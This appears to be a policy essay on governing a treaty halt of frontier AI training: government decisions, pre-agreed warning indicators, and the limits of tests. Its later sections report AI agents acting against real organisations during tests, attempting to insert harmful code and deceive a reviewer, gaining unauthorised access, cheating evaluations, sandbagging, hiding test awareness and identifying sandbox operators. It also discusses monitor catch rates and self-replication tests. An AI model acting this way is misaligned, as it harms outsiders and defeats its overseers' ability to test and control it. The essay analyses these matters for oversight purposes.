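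## The case for governments deciding on scientific advice

If the institutes tested the Californian model and a new agency made the halt finding, its Director-General alone could stop frontier training in California, London and Shanghai for a month. No voter there would have chosen that official or could dismiss them. People who want governments to decide think that official should not give the order, however good the evidence.

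A halt would require large sacrifices. Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which its CEO, Amodei, called "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A treaty halt would probably last longer, and it would cover every company and perhaps the armed forces. Somebody would have to weigh the danger against lost investment, slower medical research and the risk that a rival state would cheat, and an expert on deceptive AI has no special competence in doing that. Governments also control the courts, police and intelligence services that would enforce a halt, and ministers who had opposed the decision might enforce it half-heartedly.

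In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, British prime minister Andy Burnham argues that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". This democratic argument doesn't apply to China, whose government does not answer to voters. The practical argument still applies there, because only China's government can stop a laboratory in Shanghai.

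Scientists may also be more credible if they don't decide when a halt takes effect. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to order them. The investigators can write bluntly that a part is dangerous because they don't have to decide whether to ground the fleet. If a panel's finding could stop a whole industry, governments and companies would fight over every appointment to it, and its members would know that their choice of words could have that effect.

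### Assessment and management

Regulators call the scientists' job risk assessment and the government's job risk management. The standard account of the distinction is *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 report by the US National Research Council known as the Red Book. Congress had asked for the study after years of argument over how federal agencies judged chemicals that might cause cancer.

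The Red Book divides risk assessment into four steps. Hazard identification establishes whether a substance can cause the harm. Dose-response assessment estimates how the harm grows with the dose, and exposure assessment estimates how much of the substance people encounter. Risk characterisation combines these into an estimate of how likely and how serious the harm is. Risk management is then deciding what to do, considering cost, feasibility and public opinion.

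The steps apply fairly well to the Californian model. Assessors would ask whether such a model could escape control, how the danger grows as models become more capable, and how much freedom the company gives this one. They would then estimate how likely loss of control is within, say, a year. Governments would decide whether a 2% chance justifies stopping three countries' laboratories.

An industry group had wanted one central scientific panel to assess chemicals for all the agencies. The Red Book's committee rejected the idea. It wanted agencies to keep assessing risks distinct from deciding how to regulate them, in both their reasoning and documents, but it thought assessors needed to stay in touch with the officials who would use their work.

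The European Union went further and put the two jobs in different organisations. In 2002, after "mad cow" disease had badly damaged trust in food regulation, it created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). EFSA assesses risks, and the European Commission and the member states decide what to do about them. EU food law expressly allows the Commission and the member states to consider legitimate factors besides the science.

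The EU's review of the weedkiller glyphosate shows how this arrangement works when governments deadlock. In July 2023 EFSA reported that it had found no critical areas of concern, though it listed gaps in the data. The member states voted twice that autumn on renewing the approval, which was about to expire, but did not reach the required majority for or against. The Commission then renewed it for ten years on its own, as EU rules allow in a deadlock. The fallback rule therefore decided the outcome, months after the scientists had finished. If a halt treaty has no such rule, training continues when governments deadlock.

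### Value judgements inside the science

The classic objection is that scientists cannot give governments a value-free assessment, because producing an assessment involves value judgements. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. The strength of evidence needed depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

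Heather Douglas, another philosopher, showed in 2000 how early in the work this happens. In 1978, 1980 and 1990, different pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats that had been fed dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, and they counted different numbers of tumours. Many slides were borderline, and a pathologist who classes those as cancer will raise more false alarms, while one who classes them as harmless will miss more real cancers. Pathologists have therefore chosen between those errors before a regulator sees the risk estimate.

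The testers in California also face borderline cases. The model scored suspiciously low and gave a false explanation for the score. The estimated danger is higher if the testers class this as deliberate deception than if they class it as a quirk of the test. Choosing the tests also requires judgment, because an assessor who tests for cyberattacks but not for deception of testers has decided which danger deserves attention.

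Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report a probability and let others act on it, without accepting or rejecting anything themselves. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that settling on a probability also means deciding that the evidence for it is good enough. A more basic difficulty for AI is that the experts often have no probability to report. A minister could not compare Uuk and colleagues' verdict of "weakly plausible" with a risk limit of 0.002% a year.

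The objection weakens the case for leaving the decision to governments less than it may seem to, because somebody's values will affect the assessment under any of the four arrangements, and under this one politicians can at least reject the result. The Red Book also offers a partial remedy. It accepted that assessors constantly have to choose between plausible assumptions, and it recommended written guidelines to make those choices consistent. Treaty negotiators could agree on similar guidelines, for instance that testers must treat an unexplained low score as deliberate until the company shows otherwise. Governments would then have made that value judgement openly and in advance, instead of leaving it to whoever runs the test.

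### AI bodies that assess without deciding

Several bodies already assess AI on these terms. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and UK AISI provides its secretariat. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of an advisory panel. The report describes what AI can do, what the risks are and how well safeguards work, but it makes no policy recommendations, which probably helps explain why rival governments could take part.

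But it would be a poor source of advice on a halt. The writers synthesise published research, while the evidence about the Californian model is in the company's records. Full editions have appeared about a year apart. The team also issued two shorter updates in late 2025, but a model that does most of its company's research could change a great deal between publications.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider membership but similar limits. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, with 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposed the members from more than 2,600 candidates who answered an open call, and no more than two could share a nationality or an employer. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.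 The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

The panel analyses existing research and produces an annual summary that must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. Its mandate excludes military AI. It has no right to enter a company or test a model, so even a unanimous warning would rest on what others had published. For a halt treaty, the vote matters more than these limits. The United States declined to endorse a panel that could only write summaries, and it seems unlikely to accept one whose advice might lead to a halt unless it had much more say over who the members were.

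The EU's scientific panel of independent experts is closer to what a halt treaty needs, because it can warn about a particular model. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, it can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. It must give its reasons and describe the facts.

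The Commission may then investigate, but it doesn't have to. It can demand documents, evaluate the model itself or through appointed experts, and require the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The last three measures apply to models on the EU market, and the Act contains no express power to stop a training run, inside or outside the EU.

The low standard of proof is the most useful part of the design. Scientists can issue an alert on suspicion because it doesn't halt anything by itself. If an alert halted training automatically, companies would insist on much stronger evidence, and the panel would have to wait for it. A halt treaty could copy the low standard but make the next step compulsory, requiring the home state to open the model to testing within days of an alert.

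### Who wants governments to decide

The most prominent recent proposal to give governments this power comes from a company it would regulate. Amodei's November 2026 plan calls for legislation on five principles. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test each model for dangers, including loss of control. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. When a much stronger model arrived, companies would have to wait before using it to build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives this waiting period as 60 to 90 days. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

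Amodei's testing principle includes the power to stop training. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes him as saying that government should be able to block releases and "internal frontier training/deployments" that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. His wording allows private testers to assess the risk and a government to decide, as the Red Book's distinction would suggest, but one agency could also do both.

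In September, Amodei suggested two ways to slow the whole industry: limiting the computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities, or blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he now prefers the thresholds, with a qualified agency in charge, because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh calls this combination close to a licence to train, since the agency could stop a model even when no disaster was imminent. A halt finding would have to meet a higher bar. But the agency's order would apply to one model in one country, while a conditional halt treaty would give governments the same kind of power over everyone at once. Amodei still considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable".

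OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay within hours of Amodei's. They want shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which companies could raise only as they proved their safeguards. Parekh notes that Altman and Brockman give government no role and propose no enforcement. Stanton reports that Amodei does not think self-regulation can be enough, because a single company that didn't comply could endanger everyone.

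David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company wanted rules that would burden its smaller competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote his reasoning that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. This is a serious objection to compulsory audits for everyone, but a much weaker one to a power to halt frontier training, because start-ups that make small custom models don't do any. Sacks had already given his alternative in September. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that he told the frontier companies to slow down without waiting for permission, while Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility.

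These are senior figures in one of the two governments whose agreement a halt would need most. If the Californian testers reported tomorrow, their advice would go to an administration that has dismissed calls to regulate AI. Elections can change that. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and are preparing legislation, but a bill still needs the president's signature. When elected governments decide, the response to the same evidence may also depend on who won the last election.

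The same administration can move fast when it wants to. Masnick, who writes for the website Techdirt, describes how in June 2026 it placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access to both. The models had been out for little more than a week. The government acted because of a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) that it had heard about from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Without an agreed route for scientific advice, a decision this large can start with a tip from a company.

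Britain's plan is milder and more international. Burnham wants the G20, which includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. Its core principle is that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and four guardrails would support it. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good ends, such as medicine, and is kept from bad actors. Demis Hassabis endorsed the call. The guardrails don't oblige any state to stop anything, and the plan doesn't say who would decide that humans were losing control. A halt treaty could add both, but states that agreed on the principle would still be far from agreeing on what should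 trigger a halt.

The events around the announcement are a small example of a government deciding on scientific advice. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham about the growing risks. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. By the next afternoon Burnham had called for the compact, announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, and had the letter published. He responded quickly, but the response did not require him to stop any company from doing anything.

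### Three limits on political delay

Governments tend to wait when advice is expensive to follow. On 21 September 2020, SAGE, the British government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, advised ministers to consider several measures against Covid-19 immediately, including a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown. England's second lockdown began on 5 November, 45 days later. A treaty that leaves the decision to governments could limit such delays in three main ways.

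A treaty could require governments to respond within a fixed time. The US Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation from crash investigators in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. For a halt, 90 days would be far too long, and two weeks might be more suitable. A deadline restricts governments the least, since they keep the whole decision, so it also achieves the least. A government can still refuse on the last day. A short deadline may even encourage refusal, because ministers who have had too little time to examine ambiguous evidence can honestly say they need more. Meanwhile, the model continues to work on its successor unless the treaty freezes that work while governments consider the advice.

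Publishing the advice makes delay more embarrassing, but does not guarantee action. SAGE's September advice became public on 12 October 2020 and the leader of the opposition demanded a circuit-breaker the next day, but ministers held out until the end of the month. UK AISI's letter became public because Burnham asked for it, and a treaty would have to take that choice away from the politicians who receive the advice. But a full account of how the Californian model deceived its testers could help rivals and thieves, and would include much of what Thurnherr would withhold even from the Network. Advisers who expect headlines may also write more cautiously. Publishing only the conclusion and its degree of confidence, and giving the signatories the evidence in a secret annex, would reduce the security risk, but outside scientists could not then check the reasoning.

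The strongest limit is a default halt, under which the duty to stop begins after a set number of days unless governments vote against it. Under the ISIA draft's emergency power, by contrast, a Director-General's order lapses unless the council confirms it. With a default halt, deadlock would lead to a halt instead of continued training. The more votes needed to reject the halt, the harder it would be to prevent.

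A default halt gives up much of what made this option attractive. The advisers' finding would take effect whenever governments failed to agree, so the advisers would come close to deciding and would lose the protection of only advising. Companies would bear the cost of any false alarm until governments voted it down. A powerful state that lacked the votes to overturn a finding might also try to disable the panel by blocking appointments, as the United States did at the World Trade Organization. A ruling in a trade dispute there takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The United States thought the appeal judges were exceeding their powers, and it blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, the appeal body could no longer hear cases.

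Negotiators could make the default less disruptive by limiting it to the model under examination. The Californian company would have to stop training unless governments voted to let it continue, while laboratories in London and Shanghai could carry on until governments voted to stop them too. The US government would object that only its own company had stopped, but that would give it a reason to call the wider vote quickly.

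## The case for indicators agreed in advance

A deadline or a default halt would shorten the argument among governments, but they would still be judging one company's model, and that company's government would be taking part. States could instead agree on measurable warning signs when they sign the treaty, set a threshold for each, and specify that the duty to halt begins once a laboratory reaches any of them. When the Californian testers reported, officials would only have to check whether a threshold had been reached, rather than judge whether loss of control was near.

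If states agree on indicators in advance, they do not have to trust anyone's discretion when the stakes are highest. During negotiations, no government knows for certain whose laboratory will reach the threshold first, so each has some reason to set it sensibly. American companies lead, so the US government could guess that one of them will get there first, but it could not know which one or when. Once a model has reached the threshold, everyone knows who would lose most from a halt. A fixed threshold also gives companies notice, so they can track their own figures and slow down or improve their safeguards before a halt becomes compulsory. And the halt would take effect without a meeting that a government could drag out.

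### Wagman's warning signs

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, published a proposal of this kind in *Fortune* three days after the AI companies' chiefs backed slower development. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that slowing down is rational for either country only if it is confident that the other is slowing down too. She does not expect the two to agree on surveillance, censorship or military use, but neither gains from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, speed up the development of their successors, evade oversight or enable a biological or cyber catastrophe.

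Wagman thinks it may be too late to intervene once such abilities have appeared, so she wants governments to agree on earlier signs. She suggests five:

- rapid growth in how much AI research AI does by itself
- increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations
- sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual increases in the use of computing power, which could mean that a company is scaling up aggressively
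- ways of working that leave people much less able to see what increasingly autonomous systems are doing

If the agreed indicators showed a dangerous capability approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, "specified development steps" would slow or pause before the capability arrived. Wagman considers this more realistic than negotiating a permanent speed limit for AI.

The response is milder than a halt to all frontier training, which suits signs that appear early and may turn out to mean little. But the proposal has no numbers yet, so negotiators would have to turn "rapid", "sharp" and "unusual" into figures, and somebody would still have to judge whether safeguards were keeping up. The Californian model seems to show the first sign, but its testers could not say whether it shows the second, because they did not know whether it had misled them on purpose.

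Wagman's belief that rivals can cooperate without trust comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose risk group she chaired. The G7 founded the FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering, and its 40 members now include China, as the Responsible AI Institute's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a model* notes. The FATF writes standards, sends experts to assess how well each country meets them, and publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses, which makes foreign banks warier of doing business there.

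In an earlier article, *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026), Wagman argues that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control. Governments ran nuclear weapons programmes at identifiable sites, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure worldwide. She takes two main lessons from the FATF. The first is that standards should assess real-world results, because rules about technical processes would be obsolete within months. The second is that breaking the standards should bring steadily heavier consequences, while compliance brings market access and cooperation. The September proposal applies the second lesson to cheating, on the grounds that governments cannot verify everything but can make the risks and penalties high enough that complying is the better strategy.

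The FATF's record supports this only in part. Wagman reports that more than 120 countries have adopted the cryptocurrency framework she helped to shape. But in *Soft Law, Hard Consequences*, Bello (2026) blames uneven enforcement on politics rather than the standards' lack of legal force. Writing as the FATF's president in *G7 France*, Elisa de Anda Madrazo reports that 69% of assessed jurisdictions have major deficiencies in handling terrorist-financing cases. The threat of lost business would also be much weaker against the United States or China than against a small economy.

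The FATF does not use automatic triggers either. Experts rate each country, poor ratings lead to a review, and the members then decide whether to list it. Years pass between assessments of the same country.

### What became of if-then commitments

The if-then commitments behind Barten's treaty come from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. Three of the co-authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and his colleagues wanted governments to adopt policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones", with requirements that tighten if AI advances quickly and relax if it does not. Until such rules were complete, companies were to make their own promises about red-line capabilities, and outsiders were to scrutinise those promises. Bengio and his colleagues also warned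 that tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, so decisions that depend on red lines need large safety margins.

One way to create a margin is to add a threshold before the red line. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, also from 2024, called for "early-warning thresholds", capability levels that would show a model might be nearing a red line. Wagman's signs serve much the same purpose.

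Anthropic had already applied the idea to itself in September 2023, when the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The company promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

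In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls the old rule a "binary trigger" and reports an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors raced ahead. A treaty would remove that difficulty by binding competitors too.

It would not remove another difficulty that Anthropic (2026) described when it announced the change. The company had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies ended. Anthropic applied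 the stricter safeguards anyway, but a government equally unsure would be much less willing to stop its whole industry as a precaution.

### How much of the research does AI do?

Wagman's first sign seems well suited to a numerical threshold. For example, negotiators could agree that frontier training must pause once AI does more than half of any laboratory's research.

Whether that has already happened depends on what "does" means. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. At Anthropic in August 2026, its model Claude "led" 26% of research and development work, meaning it completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected and approved. AI at least "collaborated" on more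 than 90%. Anthropic is well past the line if "does" means writing code or collaborating, and about halfway there if it means leading the work.

The figures of 26% and 90% rely on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates it. Epoch AI sensibly presents the list as a first attempt and asks for corrections, but this makes it awkward to use in a treaty.

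Someone would also have to decide how much each task counts. If AI runs ten thousand experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before, its share of the experiments rises sharply, even though people may still make all the important choices. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because it ignores how AI changes what work a company does.

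Negotiators might prefer to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, which is closer to what worries them. From August to October 2026, the independent evaluator METR studied this inside Anthropic, using internal data and staff interviews. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. A treaty threshold set at double speed would fall inside that range, so METR could not have told governments whether Anthropic had crossed it.

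Surveys of staff productivity leave a similar gap. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through this channel would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research disputes this conversion from productivity to progress in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guesses that progress would double once researchers effectively worked about five times faster. A fourfold gain would therefore be close to the doubling threshold if Redwood's guess is right, but far below it if Anthropic's estimate is.

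### Whose records, and how to stay under the line

Laboratories hold most of the evidence, in the form of code, logs of what AI agents did, and records of how staff spent their time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more than a dozen measures. It suggests that outsiders working from public sources start with two fairly crude ones, the number of researchers and the distribution of computing power. It recommends that governments set up confidential reporting for some of the more sensitive measures, perhaps as industry-wide totals. But such a total could hide one laboratory that was far ahead.

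A laboratory might not know its own figure even if it opened all its records. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a company can track AI use on an employee's own machine only through voluntary reporting, internal audits, close monitoring or software that guesses. Chatham House thinks China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes, so the Chinese figures might have to come from the companies' own reports.

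A company could stay at 49% without lying by splitting a large task into small requests, having a person start each one, and recording the work as collaboration. It could count more routine human work as research, which would enlarge the total. Or it could move its most automated project to a contractor that the treaty's definition of a laboratory did not cover. None of this would make the model safer. Extra approvals would add little if staff no longer read what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

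Combining several measures would make this kind of gaming harder. Chan and colleagues say that no single measure tracks automation perfectly, but different measures can compensate for one another's weaknesses. They would worry, for example, if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI's work. A company trying to avoid a halt would then have to hold down both figures.

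Bodkin and colleagues would examine people instead. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and question the staff responsible for it, who would have to answer without using AI. If the staff did not understand it well enough, development that depended on it would stop until they did. Relabelling tasks would not help a company pass, and the audit comes close to measuring the loss of human visibility in Wagman's fifth sign. Fairly few audits could also expose a widespread problem. If one piece of work in ten would fail, 22 audits would have a 90% chance of catching at least one failure. However, the auditors' grades depend on judgement, and the method has no record of use yet.

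### How fast the line goes out of date

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues put AI's share of new code at Google at 50%. By October, Bodkin and colleagues cited a figure of at least 75%. If negotiators in March had chosen 60% as the trigger for a halt, expecting it to be far off, the halt would have taken effect by autumn, whether or not people's control over AI had weakened. The share also becomes uninformative near the top, because it cannot exceed 100% however fast research goes. Compute thresholds, by contrast, trigger a halt too late, because better algorithms let more capable models stay below them.

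Anthropic's experience suggests how often a treaty's thresholds might need revising. The company lists eight versions of its policy up to May 2026, the last of which revised a threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached a ninth version that July, and five of the nine date from 2026. A company can make such changes alone, but treaty states would have to agree to each one or delegate the job.

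Better drafting may not solve the problem. In a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite, an AI researcher warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself. Judging outcomes, as Wagman prefers, should help standards last longer, but experts then have to decide whether a laboratory meets them.

### Where the discretion goes

Fixed indicators move discretion to the people who write, measure and revise them. Those who write them choose whether AI "does" a task only when it leads the work or also when it helps. At Anthropic, the share of tasks AI does is 26% under the first definition and more than 90% under the second. Those who measure them decide whether a task still counts as human work when a person gives it only perfunctory approval.

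Those who can revise the line may have the most power, because a company close to it will ask for a higher one and its government may agree. Anthropic restructured its policy before it reached the levels whose requirements it expected to be hardest to meet. If states met to revise the research line just as the Californian company approached it, they would have the argument that the line was supposed to prevent. The treaty could reduce this danger by letting states tighten a line immediately but requiring them to wait a year before loosening it.

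The trigger authority would still have a narrower job than under the other three arrangements. Suppose the Californian company reports that AI leads 48% of its research, but inspectors recount the tasks that people approved with little review and get 55%. The authority would have to choose between the two counts, without predicting loss of control or deciding how much risk is acceptable. It could defend that choice to Beijing more easily than a prediction. It would also need to rule on missing records and on dangers that none of the indicators covers. The treaty would miss those dangers unless the authority had the power to act on them, but giving it that power would again require states to trust its judgement.

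Fixed thresholds may therefore work best for starting an examination. The FATF uses poor ratings this way, and Scholefield and colleagues would do the same with compute. A laboratory that crossed the threshold would have to admit testers within days, and the trigger authority would then decide whether their findings justified a halt.

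## Can today's tests show that loss of control is near?

Suppose the Californian company crosses an agreed threshold and has to let testers in. To support a halt finding, the testers would have to show that the model is capable of escaping human control, that it tends to act against its operators' wishes, and that the company's safeguards would fail to stop it. They would need all three because a model that could escape but never tries is mainly a reason to watch its successors, and one that keeps trying is less urgent as long as it fails.

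Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses the same elements to argue that risk is low. Anthropic says that its models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that it would probably have noticed severe misalignment (a tendency to act against the intentions of the people in charge), and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the study, METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's permission, but that they could not have made it very robust.

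That conclusion might have justified a halt in the spring of 2026 under a treaty that required only that all three elements be present, but it would not have done so under one that required the escape to withstand attempts to end it. Tests also measure only today's model, while the loss of control might come from its successor.

Testers are best at measuring capability. They can ask a model to break into a practice network and see whether it succeeds, and one genuine success proves that it can. Tendencies are harder to measure because they depend on circumstances, and a model that behaves well in many invented situations may behave badly in another. Safeguards include the company's monitoring software, its access rules and the staff who respond to alerts, and an outsider can test them only with the company's help. According to the summary of METR's study, the monitors' catch rate was above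 80%, but the scenarios were artificial, and a real agent might time its actions more carefully.

### Autonomy and self-replication

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 AI systems over two years. In late 2023, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time on software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. By mid-2025, the best models succeeded more than 40% of the time. Testers normally gave each model ten attempts at each task.

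UK AISI also tests for self-replication, because a model that copied itself onto computers outside its developer's control would be very hard to switch off. Its RepliBench tests cover four stages: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy, and keeping the copy running. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install copies and keep them running. The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and UK AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

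These tests are better at ruling out dangerous capabilities than at confirming them. UK AISI reasons that a model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate by itself, but it does not claim that a model that can do them all could carry out the whole sequence. A trigger authority would need evidence that the model could. When a model scores 60%, testers can no longer rule out the danger with much confidence, but they have not shown that the model is dangerous either. Anthropic's biology tests left the company in the same position.

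The score also depends on how hard the testers try. In one experiment in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave a model for cyber tasks. The same model's success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points, and it reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% as much text processing as before. UK AISI has since reported that giving agents more computing power changes both their measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to advance. An institute with less time or computing power will therefore tend to measure lower capability in the same model.

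Cheating has the opposite effect. In July 2026 UK AISI said it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and according to the summary of METR's study, 16% of successes on hard tasks involved it. A model that finds the answer online has not shown the skill the test is meant to measure, though it has shown something about how it behaves when a task is difficult.

Testers also have to keep making the tests harder. UK AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By spring 2026 it was doubling every few months. METR's measure of the length of tasks agents can complete had reached its limit, at more than two days of human work. If all of an institute's tests are too easy, it can tell that a model is very capable, but not how much more capable it is than the last one.

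### Actions nobody requested

Testers can look for bad tendencies by giving a model a chance to misbehave. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, although models often refused to help. UK AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found no evidence that models tried, unprompted, to copy themselves or underperform on tests.

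In July 2026, a capability test produced much more worrying evidence. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on simulated networks. The agents had access to the real internet, and the testers had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions.

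Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceive its reviewer, who refused to approve it. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but said it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

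Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside UK AISI's own investigation of why Mythos 5 acted as it did. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs, but a trigger authority could not treat that as the model's general rate of misbehaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the task to solve the challenge. In others, it misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve it properly. Nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. UK AISI says it does not yet know how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

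Still, a halt finding would depend partly on this kind of evidence, and UK AISI found it somewhat by chance. The behaviour began on 25 July, but no system was monitoring the evaluation itself. The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. UK AISI is now adding a system to monitor evaluations and restricting internet access.

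Anthropic had also overlooked evidence in its own records. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set containing the fourth, which dated from January 2026 and came to light only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Evidence about the Californian model could also go unread for months, and an outside institute would struggle to search that many records without the company's help.

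After the July incident, UK AISI used simulations to test models for similar behaviour. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions of this kind more often than the company's earlier models. Simulations let testers compare models under the same conditions without putting outsiders at risk, but the results apply to real use only if the models behave the same way there.

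### Models that recognise a test

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is, and one that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call "sandbagging", will look less capable than it is. The models that are most important to catch under a halt treaty would probably be the best at misleading testers in both ways.

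UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes using an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The monitor found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging, but in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently. The sample was large enough to detect common behaviour but could miss rare behaviour. If a model planned to underperform in one run in 10,000, there would be about a three-in-four chance that none of 2,700 transcripts showed it.

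The monitor also relied on what the models wrote. Researchers can look for unspoken awareness in a model's internal activity, and Anthropic estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which it assessed in April 2026, recognised tests without saying so about 29% of the time. July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns evaluators that a model may be aware of a test even if it never mentions one, and describes measuring this awareness as an open line of research.

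More realistic loss-of-control tests would help, but they are hard to build because a model may be able to work out that a government is testing it. In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in one of its sandboxes, the sealed environments it uses for tests. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified UK AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

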